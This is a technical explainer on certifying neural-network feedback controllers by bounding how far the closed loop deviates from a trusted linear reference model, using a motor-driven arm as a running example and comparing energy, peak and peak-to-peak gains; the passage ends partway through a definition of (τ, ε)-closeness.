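# Robustness of neural-network feedback controllers: keeping the closed loop close to a trusted reference model

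## Feedback loops, learned controllers and the question of deviation

A feedback controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to compute what the machine's motors or valves should do next. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots all work this way. Engineers traditionally write a controller as a short formula, and a large body of theory lets them work out on paper how the machine will behave under it. More recently, they have also trained neural networks as controllers. A trained network can contain thousands of numbers that mean little individually, and theory built for short formulas does not directly apply to it. One way to justify trusting the network is to prove that the machine it controls never moves far from what a feedback loop with an already trusted controller would have done.

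### An arm, a motor and a loop

A rigid arm hangs from a hinge with a motor at the hinge. An operator requests an angle, say half a radian (about 29 degrees) from straight down, and the motor should move the arm there and hold it. The arm and motor together are the *plant*, the physical system being controlled. The requested angle is the *command*, written d. The *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the plant will move. For this arm, the state consists of the angle θ and its rate of change ω. The angle alone is not enough, because an arm at rest at half a radian will move differently from one swinging through that angle. The *controller* uses the command and the state to compute a *control action*, the torque τ. The torque moves the arm, and the arm's motion feeds back into the controller, so the plant and controller form a *closed loop*.

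This arm is the first case study of Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, who write its motion as

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −10 sin θ − 2ω + τ

Gravity pulls the arm back down with strength 10 sin θ, friction slows it by 2ω, and the torque adds to the acceleration, in units where one unit of torque is worth one radian per second squared. Their trusted controller fits on one line:

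τ = θ − 4ω + 9d

With the arm hanging at rest and a command of 0.5, the formula gives 4.5 units of torque and the arm starts to rise. As the arm speeds up, the term −4ω brakes it by reducing the torque. When the arm is at rest at 0.5 radian, the torque is 5 units, which would be exactly enough to hold it there if gravity's pull were 10θ. The actual pull is 10 sin θ, which is slightly weaker.

### Neural networks in the controller's place

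A neural-network controller replaces the formula with a stack of simple operations. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write out the usual form. The state enters as w₀ = x. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, and passes every entry through a fixed curve φ such as the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh). A final matrix and vector turn the last layer's output into the control action u:

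wᵢ = φ(Wᵢwᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, n, and u = Wₙ₊₁wₙ + bₙ₊₁

Training adjusts the entries of the W's and b's. A *learned controller* here is a network that has finished training and whose entries are now fixed.

Such networks can be small. Zenati and Aouf's arm network has one layer of 13 tanh units, which take in the command, the measured angle and the network's own torque. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained for a Mars lander, with six inputs (position and velocity), three layers of 40 units, three outputs and about 3,700 adjustable parameters.

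One reason to use a network as a controller is speed. Some of the best conventional controllers solve an optimisation problem at every time step, which can be too much work for a spacecraft's processor. A network needs only a fixed and fairly short list of multiplications and additions, so an engineer can run the slower controller offline, record what it does in many situations, and train a network to imitate it. Networks also suit plants with nonlinear behaviour, such as the arm under gravity, because they aren't limited to linear formulas.

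### What a test of the network alone leaves open

One check on an imitating network is to feed it recorded states and compare its torques with those of the trusted formula. The *imitation error*, α, is the difference between the two torques at the same command and state. A small α on every record is encouraging, but it does not determine how the closed loop behaves, because each torque moves the arm and the arm's new state is part of the network's next input. An early error therefore changes the states at which all later errors occur.

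Two hypothetical networks show how much this can matter. Suppose gravity's pull is exactly 10θ, the command is zero, and the recorded states cover angles within 0.01 radian of straight down. Network A always applies 0.11 units too much torque. Network B computes 12θ − 4ω + 9d, so its error is 11θ. On the recorded states, that error is at most 0.11 in magnitude, so B looks at least as good as A.

In the loop, A leaves the arm resting 0.012 radian from straight down, where the trusted formula's restoring effect of 9 units per radian balances the constant error. Under B the acceleration becomes 2θ − 6ω, so any tilt pushes the arm further from straight down. If the arm starts 0.01 radian off, its tilt soon doubles about every 2.2 seconds. After ten seconds it is 0.23 radian off, and the torque error has grown to 2.5 units at an angle that does not appear in the records.

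To show that a learned controller is reliable, researchers therefore study the network and the plant together. The European Space Agency's project page *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) considers a deep network that steers one spacecraft relative to another. A map on the page marks in green the patches within which every trajectory meets the mission's tolerances. Simulating the whole loop from many random starting points (Monte Carlo simulation) also accounts for the feedback but leaves some cases untested, and Yin and colleagues point out that it gives no formal guarantee.

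### The problem in symbols

Let x stand for the plant's state, u for the control action and y for the output that matters, such as the arm's angle. Zenati and Aouf write the learned loop as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + B̃δ, y = Cx + Du + D̃δ, u = π(d, x), x(0) = x₀

The matrices are known and π is the network. The signal δ = Δ(y) carries the *plant error*, meaning whatever the real plant does that the linear model with A, B, C and D leaves out. The analysis uses only a bound on Δ. Alongside this loop runs the *reference model*, with the trusted controller π* and no plant error:

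dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bû, ŷ = Cx̂ + Dû, û = π*(d, x̂), x̂(0) = x₀

Both loops receive the same command d and start from the same state x₀. The *deviation* is the difference between their outputs at time t, z(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t). The problem is to find an upper bound on the size of z that holds for every command in a given set and every plant error in a given class.

Subtracting one loop from the other shows where deviation comes from. With ζ = x − x̂,

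dζ/dt = Aζ + Bμ + B̃δ, ζ(0) = 0, μ = π(d, x) − π*(d, x̂)

The difference starts at zero and stays there unless the controllers' actions differ (μ) or the plant differs from its model (δ). It starts at zero because Zenati and Aouf explicitly assume that the engineer knows the plant's initial state and can start the reference model there. Otherwise the loops would start in different states for a reason unrelated to the network.

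For the arm, the plant error δ is 10(θ − sin θ), and it causes a deviation even when the imitation is perfect (α = 0 everywhere). Suppose the trusted formula itself controls the real arm and the command is 0.5 radian. The reference model settles at 0.500 radian, while the real arm settles at about 0.527 because gravity is a little weaker than in the model. The deviation is therefore about 0.027 radian.

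The choice of command set matters just as much. For a constant command above roughly 0.94 radian, the equation 10 sin θ = θ + 9d has no solution near the commanded angle. The torque then exceeds gravity's pull all the way up, so the real arm swings over the top while the reference model comes to rest. A bound that holds for commands of half a radian can fail completely at one radian, so the claim needs to include the set of commands it covers.

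### Norms and gains

"The size of z" needs a definition, because z is a whole history and not a single number. The *energy norm* (mathematicians write L2) squares the signal, adds up the squares over all time and takes the root:

‖z‖₂ = (∫₀^∞ |z(t)|² dt)^½

The *peak norm* (L-infinity) is the largest size the signal ever reaches:

‖z‖∞ = sup |z(t)| over all t ≥ 0

Suppose the operator commands 0.5 radian for 36 seconds and then zero. The command's energy norm is √(0.25 × 36) = 3, and its peak norm is 0.5. With the trusted formula on the real arm, the deviation is about 0.027 radian for most of those 36 seconds, which gives an energy norm of about 0.16 and a peak norm of 0.027. A spike of 0.64 radian lasting a sixteenth of a second would have the same energy norm but a peak about 24 times as high, so the choice of norm matters for safety. Zenati and Aouf's definitions require d and x̂ to have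 finite energy, so they exclude a command held at 0.5 forever, whose energy norm is infinite.

A *gain* compares the size of what comes out with the size of what went in. Zenati and Aouf divide the deviation by the combined energy of the command and the reference model's state:

‖z‖₂ / √(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²) < γ and ‖z‖∞ / √(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²) < σ

The left-hand ratio is the Relative Integral Square Error (RISE), and the right-hand one is the Supreme Square Error (SSE). Both compare norms rather than squares, despite their names. γ is the *energy gain* and σ is the *energy-to-peak gain*. In the 36-second example, the reference state has an energy norm of about 3.04, the denominator is about 4.27, RISE is roughly 0.037, and SSE is roughly 0.006.

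These ratios are for one command and one plant error. The numbers γ and σ must exceed the ratio in every admissible case, so a single run can show that a proposed γ is too small but not that it is large enough. A proven γ limits the deviation for each command. With γ = 0.05 and a denominator of 4.27, the deviation's energy norm is at most about 0.21.

### Stable, on target, or near the reference

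Stability, tracking and closeness to a reference are different properties of a loop that are easily confused. A loop is *stable*, roughly, if its state returns to its resting point after a small push. Yin and colleagues prove a result of this kind and compute an ellipsoid guaranteed to lie inside the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its resting point. A loop *tracks* when its output y is close to the command d. It stays *close to a reference* when y is close to the reference output ŷ.

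The arm example shows that stability, tracking accuracy and closeness to the reference are different properties. The reference model is stable, but half a second after a command of 0.5 radian it has reached only 0.22 radian. A learned loop that made the same movement twice as fast would be at 0.40 radian by then. It would also be stable and would track the command better than the reference does, yet it would deviate from the reference by 0.18 radian. Whether closeness is worth having therefore depends on how good the reference is. Closeness over a short time is also no evidence of stability. With network B from the earlier example, the arm stays within 0.02 radian of the reference for the first two seconds, although the loop is unstable.

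Zenati and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call their approach more general than estimating a region of attraction because convergence to a resting point is a special case of tracking. An engineer can use the ellipsoid to determine which starting states are safe, but cannot get this information from γ. γ does limit how far the output strays on the way to the resting point, which convergence alone does not. Zenati and colleagues also say that the worst-case figure indicates the *likelihood* of undesirable behaviour, but a worst-case bound contains no probabilities.

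### Where the keep-close formulation came from

The name "keep-close" comes from a project that the European Space Agency funded under the title "Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation and verification" (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control). The project ran from April 2021 to February 2023 and used a Mars landing as its test scenario. City, University of London led it, with the French civil aviation university ENAC and the companies Numalis and Spin.Works as subcontractors. In the project's *Executive Summary Report*, Zenati (2023) lists two lines of work on robustness: City's comparison with a reference model, and ENAC's computation of *reachable sets*, the sets of states the loop can reach.

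The first version of the preprint is dated 13 December 2022. The July 2023 revision has four authors, two of them from the agency, including the officer responsible for the contract. The journal version, by Zenati and Aouf alone, appeared in August 2026 in the *International Journal of Robust and Nonlinear Control*.

The definition of the gain changed between the 2023 preprint and the 2026 article. In the preprint, the denominator is √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²), which includes the output of the loop being examined. Zenati and colleagues therefore needed an extra step to get a bound that depends only on the reference. That step gives ‖z‖₂ < 2γ/(1 − γ) · ‖ŷ‖₂, which makes sense only for γ below 1. In the article, the denominator contains only the command and the reference state, which an engineer can compute before connecting the network to the plant. The γ values in the two papers are therefore different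 ratios, even where they describe the same arm.

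## The reference model and what closeness to it can guarantee

Closeness to a reference model is only as useful as the model is good, so the engineer has to justify the model before comparing anything with it. Zenati and Aouf require a linear model whose equations are fully known, a controller designed by classical methods, and stability and performance that have already been established.

### Why an engineer can trust the arm's reference

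Putting the trusted formula τ = θ − 4ω + 9d into the linear model of the arm gives

dθ̂/dt = ω̂, dω̂/dt = −9θ̂ − 6ω̂ + 9d

These equations have the characteristic polynomial s² + 6s + 9 = (s + 3)². Both roots are −3, so with a zero command every motion is a combination of e^(−3t) and t·e^(−3t), which both decay to zero. This proves stability for every starting state.

Engineers also want to know the loop's *stability margins*, meaning how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. Suppose a badly calibrated motor multiplies the feedback part of the torque, θ − 4ω, by a factor k. The polynomial becomes s² + (2 + 4k)s + (10 − k), and the loop stays stable for every k from 0 up to 10, so the motor could respond almost ten times too strongly. A similar calculation shows that the loop tolerates a delay of up to about 0.40 seconds between measuring the state and applying the torque. Such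 margins can be calculated exactly for linear loops but not, in general, for loops that contain a neural network.

These margins are a reason to trust the controller π*. The reference model is only a trajectory calculated with no delay, miscalibrated motor or plant error. A long record of π* working well on real machines is therefore evidence about a loop that deviates from the reference, as the real arm does by 0.027 radian. This deviation may matter more for a strongly nonlinear plant such as the lander, for which Zenati and Aouf also use a linear reference.

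### Which references a plant can copy

An engineer might prefer to write down the desired behaviour directly, as dx̂/dt = A_r x̂ + B_r d, without deriving it from a controller. In that case it is necessary to check that the plant is able to behave that way. With the linear controller u = Kx + K_d d, the nominal plant becomes

dx/dt = (A + BK)x + BK_d d

It copies the reference exactly only if some K and K_d satisfy

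A + BK = A_r and BK_d = B_r

This *matching condition* requires every column of A_r − A and of B_r to be a linear combination of the columns of B. Physically, the controller can only change the parts of the motion that its actuator acts on.

For the arm, A has the rows (0, 1) and (−10, −2), and B is the column (0, 1), because torque enters only the equation for acceleration. The reference matrix above has the rows (0, 1) and (−9, −6). Subtracting A from it leaves the rows (0, 0) and (1, −4). The product BK has a zero first row and K as its second row, so K = (1, −4) solves the equation. Together with K_d = 9, this K gives the trusted formula again.

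Now suppose the engineer wants the angle to approach the command at a rate proportional to the gap between them, dθ̂/dt = −3θ̂ + 3d. For a constant command, the velocity then obeys dω̂/dt = −3ω̂, so A_r has the rows (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Its first row minus the first row of A is (−3, −1), which no K can produce because the first row of BK is zero. This reference is stable, with both roots at −3 as before, but after a command of 0.5 radian it starts moving at 1.5 radians per second immediately. An arm at rest can't do that with a finite torque, though it could come close with a very large torque at the start.

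A neural network's action also reaches the plant only through B, so if the matching condition fails, no network can reproduce the reference from every state. The keep-close method satisfies this condition automatically, because its reference combines the plant's own A and B with an actual controller.

The same reasoning applies to plant errors. The part of gravity missing from the arm's linear model, 10(θ − sin θ), appears in the acceleration equation, where the torque also acts. A network that subtracted this amount from the trusted formula would make the real arm follow the reference exactly. No torque could cancel an error in the equation dθ/dt = ω at the moment it occurred.

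### Controllers that change while they run

Comparing a loop with a reference model is much older than neural-network verification. In *model reference adaptive control* (MRAC), the controller adjusts its own parameters during operation to reduce the difference between the plant and the reference. Debbache, Bennia and Goléa (2006), in *Neural Network-Based MRAC Control of Dynamic Nonlinear Systems*, do this with neural networks. Their plant has the form

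dx/dt = Ax + b[f(x) + g(x)u]

where f and g are unknown functions. One small network supplies a feedback gain that varies with the state, and another supplies the gain on the command. These do the work of K and K_d in the matching condition. A further network cancels a bounded part of f that doesn't fit into the feedback term. The plant and the reference are both chains of integrators in which the control action enters only the last equation, so a match is possible in principle.

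The internal curves of the networks stay fixed, and only the output weights change. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the output error times the signals passing through it. For example, if the plant's output is below the reference while the command is positive, the weights on the command grow and the control input increases. A *projection* rule keeps the weights within a preset range.

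Debbache and colleagues prove that the energy of the tracking error up to any time T is at most a constant plus a multiple of the energy of a residual signal, which is made up of the approximation errors that remain even with the best weights. The engineer has to assume a limit on those errors. Their theorem also bounds the size of the state at each moment, but that bound has no term for the initial error, so it can fail at the start if the plant begins far from the reference and the residual is small. Their proof supports this state bound only once the error has entered a certain region.

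In *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, Cao and Hovakimyan mainly criticize conventional MRAC for its behavior in this early period. It can produce large errors or violent control signals before it converges. Faster adaptation reduces the tracking error but introduces high frequencies into the control signal and makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

Their alternative, *L1 adaptive control*, is for plants of the form dx/dt = Ax + b(u − pᵀx), where p is a list of unknown parameters within known limits. It works as follows:

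1. A fixed feedback −Kᵀx gives the loop a stable matrix A_m = A − bKᵀ.
2. A simulated copy of the plant runs alongside the real one, with an estimate p̂ in place of p.
3. The difference between the simulated and measured states drives p̂, at a speed set by an adaptation gain Γ.
4. The controller cancels the estimated disturbance p̂ᵀx, but only after a low-pass filter has removed its fast components.

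The reference system is the same loop with the true p in place of the estimate, and with the filter still present. Cao and Hovakimyan prove that the state's distance from this reference never exceeds c₁/√Γ. Making Γ four times larger therefore halves the bound. A similar bound covers the control signal, which they say earlier work on transients had left out. (Anyone computing c₁ should be careful: the theorem divides by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix P, but the preceding lemma only justifies the smallest, which can give a larger bound.)

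This reference depends on the unknown p, so nobody can calculate its trajectory in advance. A separate bound limits how far it can be from a response that the engineer can calculate. That bound uses the *L1 gain* of a linear system, which is the total area under the absolute value of its response to a brief unit impulse. The peak of the output is never more than the L1 gain times the peak of the input. Consider the system whose input is the disturbance left over after filtering and whose output is the state, and let λ be its L1 gain times the largest possible size of p. If λ < 1, the loop is stable, and the distance between the unknown reference and the calculable response is at most proportional to λ/(1 − λ).

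A plant with one state, A_m = −3, b = 1 and p between −2 and 2 shows how much the filter matters. With a first-order filter that passes signals up to about 30 radians per second, λ is about 0.10, and the two responses differ by at most 0.058 for commands up to 0.5 in size. With a filter at 3 radians per second, λ rises to 0.49 and the bound to 0.48, almost as large as the command. A faster filter tightens the bound, but removing the filter turns the design back into a kind of MRAC, and the bound on the control signal becomes infinite. *Novel NN Adaptive Control Architecture* (Cao and Hovakimyan, 2007) extends the design to plants with unknown nonlinearities and a neural-network controller, and again uses the ideal, non-adaptive version to define the reference.

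A certificate for a frozen network, by contrast, covers one fixed function, and the engineer completes the calculation before the machine starts. Zenati and Aouf stress that they can certify an already trained network without changing it. But the network can't adjust to circumstances outside the certificate. If someone doubles the load on the arm, an adaptive controller can change its weights, while the frozen network keeps the same ones. The bound then still applies only if the engineer had included such a load in the class of plant errors.

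Updating a model online also creates a problem that a frozen network does not have. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, studies controllers that refit a model, possibly a deep network, to all past data at every step and then choose the action that the model predicts will hit the target. In Li's example, the model always fits the past data perfectly, but the loop is still unstable. The plant's output starts at 1 and the target is 0. Away from zero, the plant outputs whatever the controller applies. The fitted model matches this behavior at every earlier state but adds a false term, −2y, near the current state y. The controller therefore applies 2y to cancel it, and the real output doubles. At the next step, a new perfect fit places the false term near the new state, and the output doubles again.

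Li avoids this failure by restricting the model's parameters to a known bounded set, or by penalising values outside it. Under further conditions, the average squared tracking error then converges to the variance of the noise, the lowest level achievable in the long run. A guarantee about the average is weaker than a limit on the deviation at each moment. A single error of 10 units in a million steps adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error, but it could damage a machine.

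### Aircraft and their simple equivalents

Aircraft engineers have long had to decide how closely an aircraft must match a simple model. Hodgkinson and Mitchell, in *Handling Qualities*, define handling qualities as the features of an aircraft's dynamic behaviour that let a pilot control it precisely with little effort. Modern flight-control software makes this behaviour complicated, so engineers fit a *low-order equivalent system*, a simple model that reproduces the aircraft's main motions, and assess that model instead. The assessment is valid only if the pilot would hardly notice the difference between the model and the aircraft.

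Engineers measure the difference between the aircraft and the model at each frequency. When a pilot moves the stick back and forth at a steady rate, the aircraft responds with a certain amplitude and lag. The mismatch at that frequency is the ratio of the aircraft's amplitude to the model's, together with the difference between their lags. *Analytical Development of an Equivalent System Mismatch Function* (Anderson, 1993) describes using limits on this mismatch to check whether a simple model is valid.

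The best-known limits come from Wood and Hodgkinson's 1980 work, which used pilots' ratings of whether they noticed added dynamics. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Maximum Unnoticeable Added Dynamics* (Matamoros, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes the limits as narrow at the frequencies that matter most for manual control and much wider above and below them. They have become a de facto standard, although in December 1997 the Department of Defense (1997) cancelled MIL-STD-1797A, its 1990 standard for the flying qualities of piloted aircraft. It kept the technical content in a handbook that engineers should use for guidance but not cite as a requirement.

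Other researchers had argued that the limits should depend on how quickly the original aircraft responds, which would rule out a single set for all aircraft. Matamoros and colleagues tested this with seven participants in a simulated pitch-tracking task. They used a slower and a faster aircraft model, added dynamics of varying severity to each, and fitted a five-parameter model of the pilot's control behaviour to the results. The added dynamics changed the pilots' behaviour in line with the existing limits, and they found no sign that the effect depended on the aircraft. But with only seven people and one task, a modest dependence could easily have gone undetected.

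These limits are based on what pilots notice, not on the distance to a hazard, so showing that a learned controller meets them does not bound how far the aircraft strays. They do suggest that the acceptable deviation can vary with frequency, whereas an energy gain γ weights the deviation's energy equally at every frequency. An engineer could account for this in a keep-close analysis by filtering the deviation before measuring it.

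### From closeness to safety

Zenati and Aouf want to check whether the learned loop stays near enough to its reference to meet prescribed safety requirements. Getting from "near" to "safe" takes an argument with three premises:

1. For every command in the stated set, the reference output stays at least a distance m from the unsafe set.
2. For every such command and every plant error in the stated class, the peak deviation is at most b.
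3. b is smaller than m.

The learned loop's output therefore never enters the unsafe set. At any moment, it is within b of the reference output, which is at least m from that set, so the learned loop's output is at least m − b from the set.

Suppose the arm would hit a wall at 0.6 radian and the commands never exceed 0.5 radian in size. The reference responds to a unit impulse in the command with the angle 9t·e^(−3t), which is never negative and has a total area of 1, so the L1 gain is 1. If the reference starts from rest, its angle therefore never exceeds the largest command in size, even if the command swings back and forth. The angle stays within 0.5 radian, which proves the premise about the reference with m = 0.1 for every command in the set. A linear reference is useful largely because these calculations are short.

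Suppose also that this arm has a proven energy-to-peak gain of σ = 0.02. For the earlier command of 0.5 radian lasting 36 seconds, the combined energy norm is 4.27, so b is about 0.085. This is less than 0.1, so the arm can't reach the wall. If the same command lasts 72 seconds, the energy norm rises to about 6.0 and b to 0.12, so the bound no longer rules out hitting the wall. The bound grows because the command lasts longer, even though the arm has not become more dangerous. When b exceeds m, the bound can't settle whether the arm is safe, because the true deviation could be far below b.

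Each premise can fail in practice, and an unsafe reference is the simplest case. If the operator commands 0.7 radian, the reference settles beyond the wall. If the deviation stays below 0.09 radian, the learned arm will move toward an angle above 0.61 radian, still beyond the wall, so staying close to the reference guarantees a collision. The tenfold gain margin does not prevent this, because it concerns stability, not position. The same thing can happen after deployment if someone moves the wall or adds equipment near the arm without rechecking the reference.

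A variable that the output leaves out can also be dangerous. Suppose the output y contains only the angle, and the network adds a torque oscillation of 20 units at 100 radians per second. The arm responds too slowly to follow it, so the angle changes by only about 0.002 radian. But the motor has to produce swings four times as large as the 5 units that hold the reference arm at 0.5 radian, which could overheat it or damage its gears. The remedy is to include speed and torque in the output, which Zenati and Aouf's form y = Cx + Du allows. The engineer then has to show that the reference keeps a margin in each of these variables and scale them sensibly, because a single norm would otherwise add radians to units of torque.

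The premise about b needs a bound on the peak. The energy gain γ does not provide one, however small it is, so reporting only γ leaves this argument incomplete.

### When the learned controller is better than its reference

Engineers often train a network hoping it will outperform the existing controller, so one objection to this approach is that a closeness test counts every improvement as an error. In the linear model, the arm that moves twice as fast as its reference never overshoots a 0.5 radian command, so it never comes within 0.1 radian of the wall. Yet its deviation of 0.18 radian is larger than m, so the margin argument cannot certify it. Training the network to pass the test would mean making the arm slower.

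The usual reply is that a known standard is easier to check than a full safety specification. To verify the fast arm directly, someone has to state everything that would make its motion unacceptable, including limits on speed, torque and vibration, and then prove that the network respects them. A reference model already contains many of these judgements. In this example, comparing the arm with the reference also reveals a drawback that the angle alone does not show. The faster movement requires the torque formula −26θ − 10ω + 36d, which gives 18 units at the start of a 0.5 radian command, compared with 4.5 for the trusted formula. Whether the faster arm is an improvement depends on how much torque the motor can withstand.

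The reply is only partly convincing, because the premise about the reference still requires the engineer to specify the unsafe set. If nobody considered the motor when designing the reference, staying close to it will protect the motor only by luck. The approach does let the engineer do the difficult calculation, the bound b for a network on an uncertain plant, without considering the wall. If the wall moves, the engineer only has to recompute m for a linear model, and b remains valid for the same commands and plant errors.

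If the engineer wants the faster response, they can also build a faster reference, with both roots at −6, and measure the network against it. The matching condition holds because the torque formula above achieves it on the nominal arm. The engineer then has to check the new reference, including whether the motor can supply 18 units, and recompute the bound b, because the deviation is now a different signal.

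## Measures of closeness between two closed loops

The margin argument needs a bound on the peak deviation, which the energy gain γ does not provide. An engineer stating any bound on deviation must choose what to measure and what to divide it by, and both choices affect what the bound means.

### The exact gains

Let N be the denominator that Zenati and Aouf use in both ratios, √(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²). The exact gains are the worst values of the two ratios:

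γ* = sup ‖z‖₂ / N (for RISE) and σ* = sup ‖z‖∞ / N (for SSE)

Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no case exceeds. The cases are all combinations of a command in the stated set, a plant error in the stated class and a starting state, except those with N = 0. A certificate gives a proven upper bound on γ or σ.

The energy gain limits the squared error that accumulates over a whole run, which suits a telescope whose image blurs as it drifts off target. The energy-to-peak gain limits the largest distance between the two loops' outputs at any instant. It suits a robot arm next to a wall, where one large deviation could cause a collision.

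The two ratios behave differently when a command lasts longer. For the earlier 36-second command, RISE is about 0.037 and SSE about 0.006. If the operator holds the same command for an hour, RISE settles near 0.038, because the deviation and N both grow with the square root of time. SSE falls toward zero, because N keeps growing while the peak stays at 0.027 radian. But a proven σ must also hold for short commands, so the bound σN becomes very loose for long ones, as in the wall example.

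The unit of time cancels in RISE because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. SSE divides a peak by an energy norm, so σ depends on the unit of time. Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds makes σ about 32 times smaller for the same arm.

### Two choices of denominator

In mild cases, using the denominator from the 2023 preprint by Zenati and colleagues, √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²), changes the ratio little. For the 36-second command, the ratio is still about 0.037.

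The difference matters when the learned loop behaves badly, because the older ratio has a ceiling. The triangle inequality gives ‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≤ ‖y‖₂ + ‖ŷ‖₂, and for any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Therefore

‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≤ √2 · √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²)

and the ratio can never exceed √2, about 1.41. It reaches √2 when the learned arm does the exact opposite of the reference, y = −ŷ. A "bound" of γ = 1.5 would therefore be true of every pair of loops with finite-energy outputs. If the learned output is a hundred times the reference output, the older ratio is only 0.99. With the 2026 denominator, the same behavior under the 36-second command gives a ratio of about 69.

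To remove the unknown y and reach their factor 2γ/(1 − γ), Zenati and colleagues use ‖y‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₂ + ‖ŷ‖₂. They also replace the square root with a simple sum, which loses some accuracy. Keeping the square root and solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

‖z‖₂ ≤ [γ² + γ√(2 − γ²)] / (1 − γ²) · ‖ŷ‖₂

For γ = 0.1, this limits the deviation's energy norm to 15% of the reference output's, compared with 22% from their formula. Both formulas require γ < 1, because the ratio no longer bounds the output once γ reaches 1.

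The 2026 denominator contains only signals known in advance. Because it includes the reference state, the ratio also works when the arm starts away from rest with a zero command. The loops can still deviate in that case, but dividing by the command's energy alone would mean dividing by zero.

This denominator also has a weakness, because the arm's state combines an angle with a speed and N depends on the units of each. If the engineer writes the speed in degrees per second and leaves the angle in radians, N for the 36-second command rises from 4.27 to about 35, and RISE falls from 0.037 to 0.0045, although the arm moves exactly as before. Zenati and Aouf avoid the problem in their arm calculation by dividing by the command and the reference angle only. In general, a value of γ means little without its denominator and units.

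### Why small energy does not mean a small peak

Zenati and Aouf introduce SSE as a less conservative measure than RISE, arguing that ‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≥ ‖y − ŷ‖∞. The 2023 preprint contains the same remark. This inequality is false in general. For example, a pulse of height 10 that lasts 0.001 seconds has a peak norm of 10 but an energy norm of √(10² × 0.001) ≈ 0.316.

The peak of a list of numbers is never larger than its energy norm, because the sum of the squares is at least as large as the biggest square. This inequality doesn't hold in general for continuous-time signals, because their energy norm also depends on how long each value lasts. For example, a pulse with a constant height of 10 that lasts one millisecond has an energy norm of 10 if time is measured in milliseconds, but about 0.32 if time is measured in seconds.

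The mistake does not affect Zenati and Aouf's bound σ, because its proof does not use the remark. But anyone who treats γN as a limit on the peak could be badly wrong. A jump of 1 radian lasting 0.045 seconds fits within the energy limit for the 36-second command at γ = 0.05, yet would put the arm through the wall. Zenati and Aouf suggest using the RISE and SSE values to draw a certified envelope around the reference trajectory, but γ alone cannot determine its width at any given moment.

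An energy bound does limit the peak if there is also a bound on how fast the deviation changes. A real arm can't jump by a radian in an instant, because its speed would have to be enormous. To make this precise, suppose that z starts at zero and returns to zero, and write ż for its rate of change. The derivative of |z|² is 2zᵀż. Integrating it from the start to time t, and then from t to the end, gives two expressions for the same quantity:

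|z(t)|² = 2∫₀ᵗ zᵀż ds and |z(t)|² = −2∫ₜ^∞ zᵀż ds

Averaging them gives |z(t)|² ≤ ∫₀^∞ |z||ż| ds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the integral of a product to the product of the two energy norms, so

‖z‖∞² ≤ ‖z‖₂ · ‖ż‖₂

A triangular pulse that rises to 10 and falls back within 0.001 seconds has an energy norm of 0.183, and its slope has an energy norm of 632. The inequality therefore limits the peak to 10.7, which is close to the actual peak of 10.

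For the arm, ż is the difference between the two angular speeds. Suppose an engineer proves an energy gain of 0.04 for the angle deviation and 0.01 for the speed deviation, with the same N. Then the peak angle deviation is at most √(0.04 × 0.01) · N = 0.02N, so the two energy gains together give an energy-to-peak gain.

The deviation in angle starts at zero because both arms start in the same state. It returns to zero if z and ż both have finite energy. This argument may not work if the output includes the torque, because the network and the trusted formula can apply different torques at the first instant.

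### Peak-to-peak gain

The energy-to-peak bound grows with the length of the command because N does. A *peak-to-peak gain* κ avoids this by comparing peaks with peaks:

‖z‖∞ ≤ κ‖d‖∞

It also covers a command that the operator holds forever, which RISE and SSE exclude. This form of the bound assumes that both arms start from rest.

The arm under the trusted formula shows how such a bound can work. Subtracting the reference equations from those of the real arm gives

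d²z/dt² + 6 dz/dt + 9z = 10(θ − sin θ)

A unit impulse on the right-hand side produces the response t·e^(−3t), whose area is 1/9, so the peak of z is at most one ninth of the peak of the right-hand side. For commands of up to 0.5 radian, the reference angle never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. As long as the deviation is at most 0.03, the real angle is at most 0.53, and the right-hand side is at most 10(0.53 − sin 0.53) ≈ 0.245. One ninth of that is about 0.0272, so the deviation can't reach 0.03. Repeating the calculation with each new limit, starting from 0.0272, lowers the limit to about 0.0267.

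This bound holds for every command within 0.5 radian, however long it lasts and however often it changes direction. It corresponds to a gain of κ ≈ 0.053 and is almost exact, because the arm settles 0.027 radian from the reference. The gain applies only to this set of commands, though. For constant commands above about 0.94 radian, the real arm swings over the top and no such κ exists.

A peak-to-peak gain does not distinguish a brief excursion from a long one, so an engineer who cares about both clearance and accumulated error also needs an energy gain. Zenati and Aouf's two theorems do not provide a peak-to-peak gain, so the engineer would have to obtain it some other way.

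### Allowing for small shifts in time

The measures so far compare the two outputs at the same instant, which can make a slight delay look like a serious error. Suppose one output steps from 0 to 0.5 at time 1 and the other makes the same step 0.1 seconds later. The peak deviation is 0.5, the full height of the step, which is the same as if the second output had never moved. The energy norm of the deviation is 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.16.

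*Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) studies how to measure the distance between a model and another model derived from it. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines a distance that allows errors in both time and value. One of its examples compares two versions of an engine's fuel controller, a more detailed one that uses look-up tables and a simpler one that replaces the tables with polynomials. Because looking up a value is typically faster than calculating a polynomial, the engineers expect the outputs to differ slightly in timing as well as in value.

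Two outputs y and ŷ are *(τ, ε)-close* over a test of length T if they meet these conditions:

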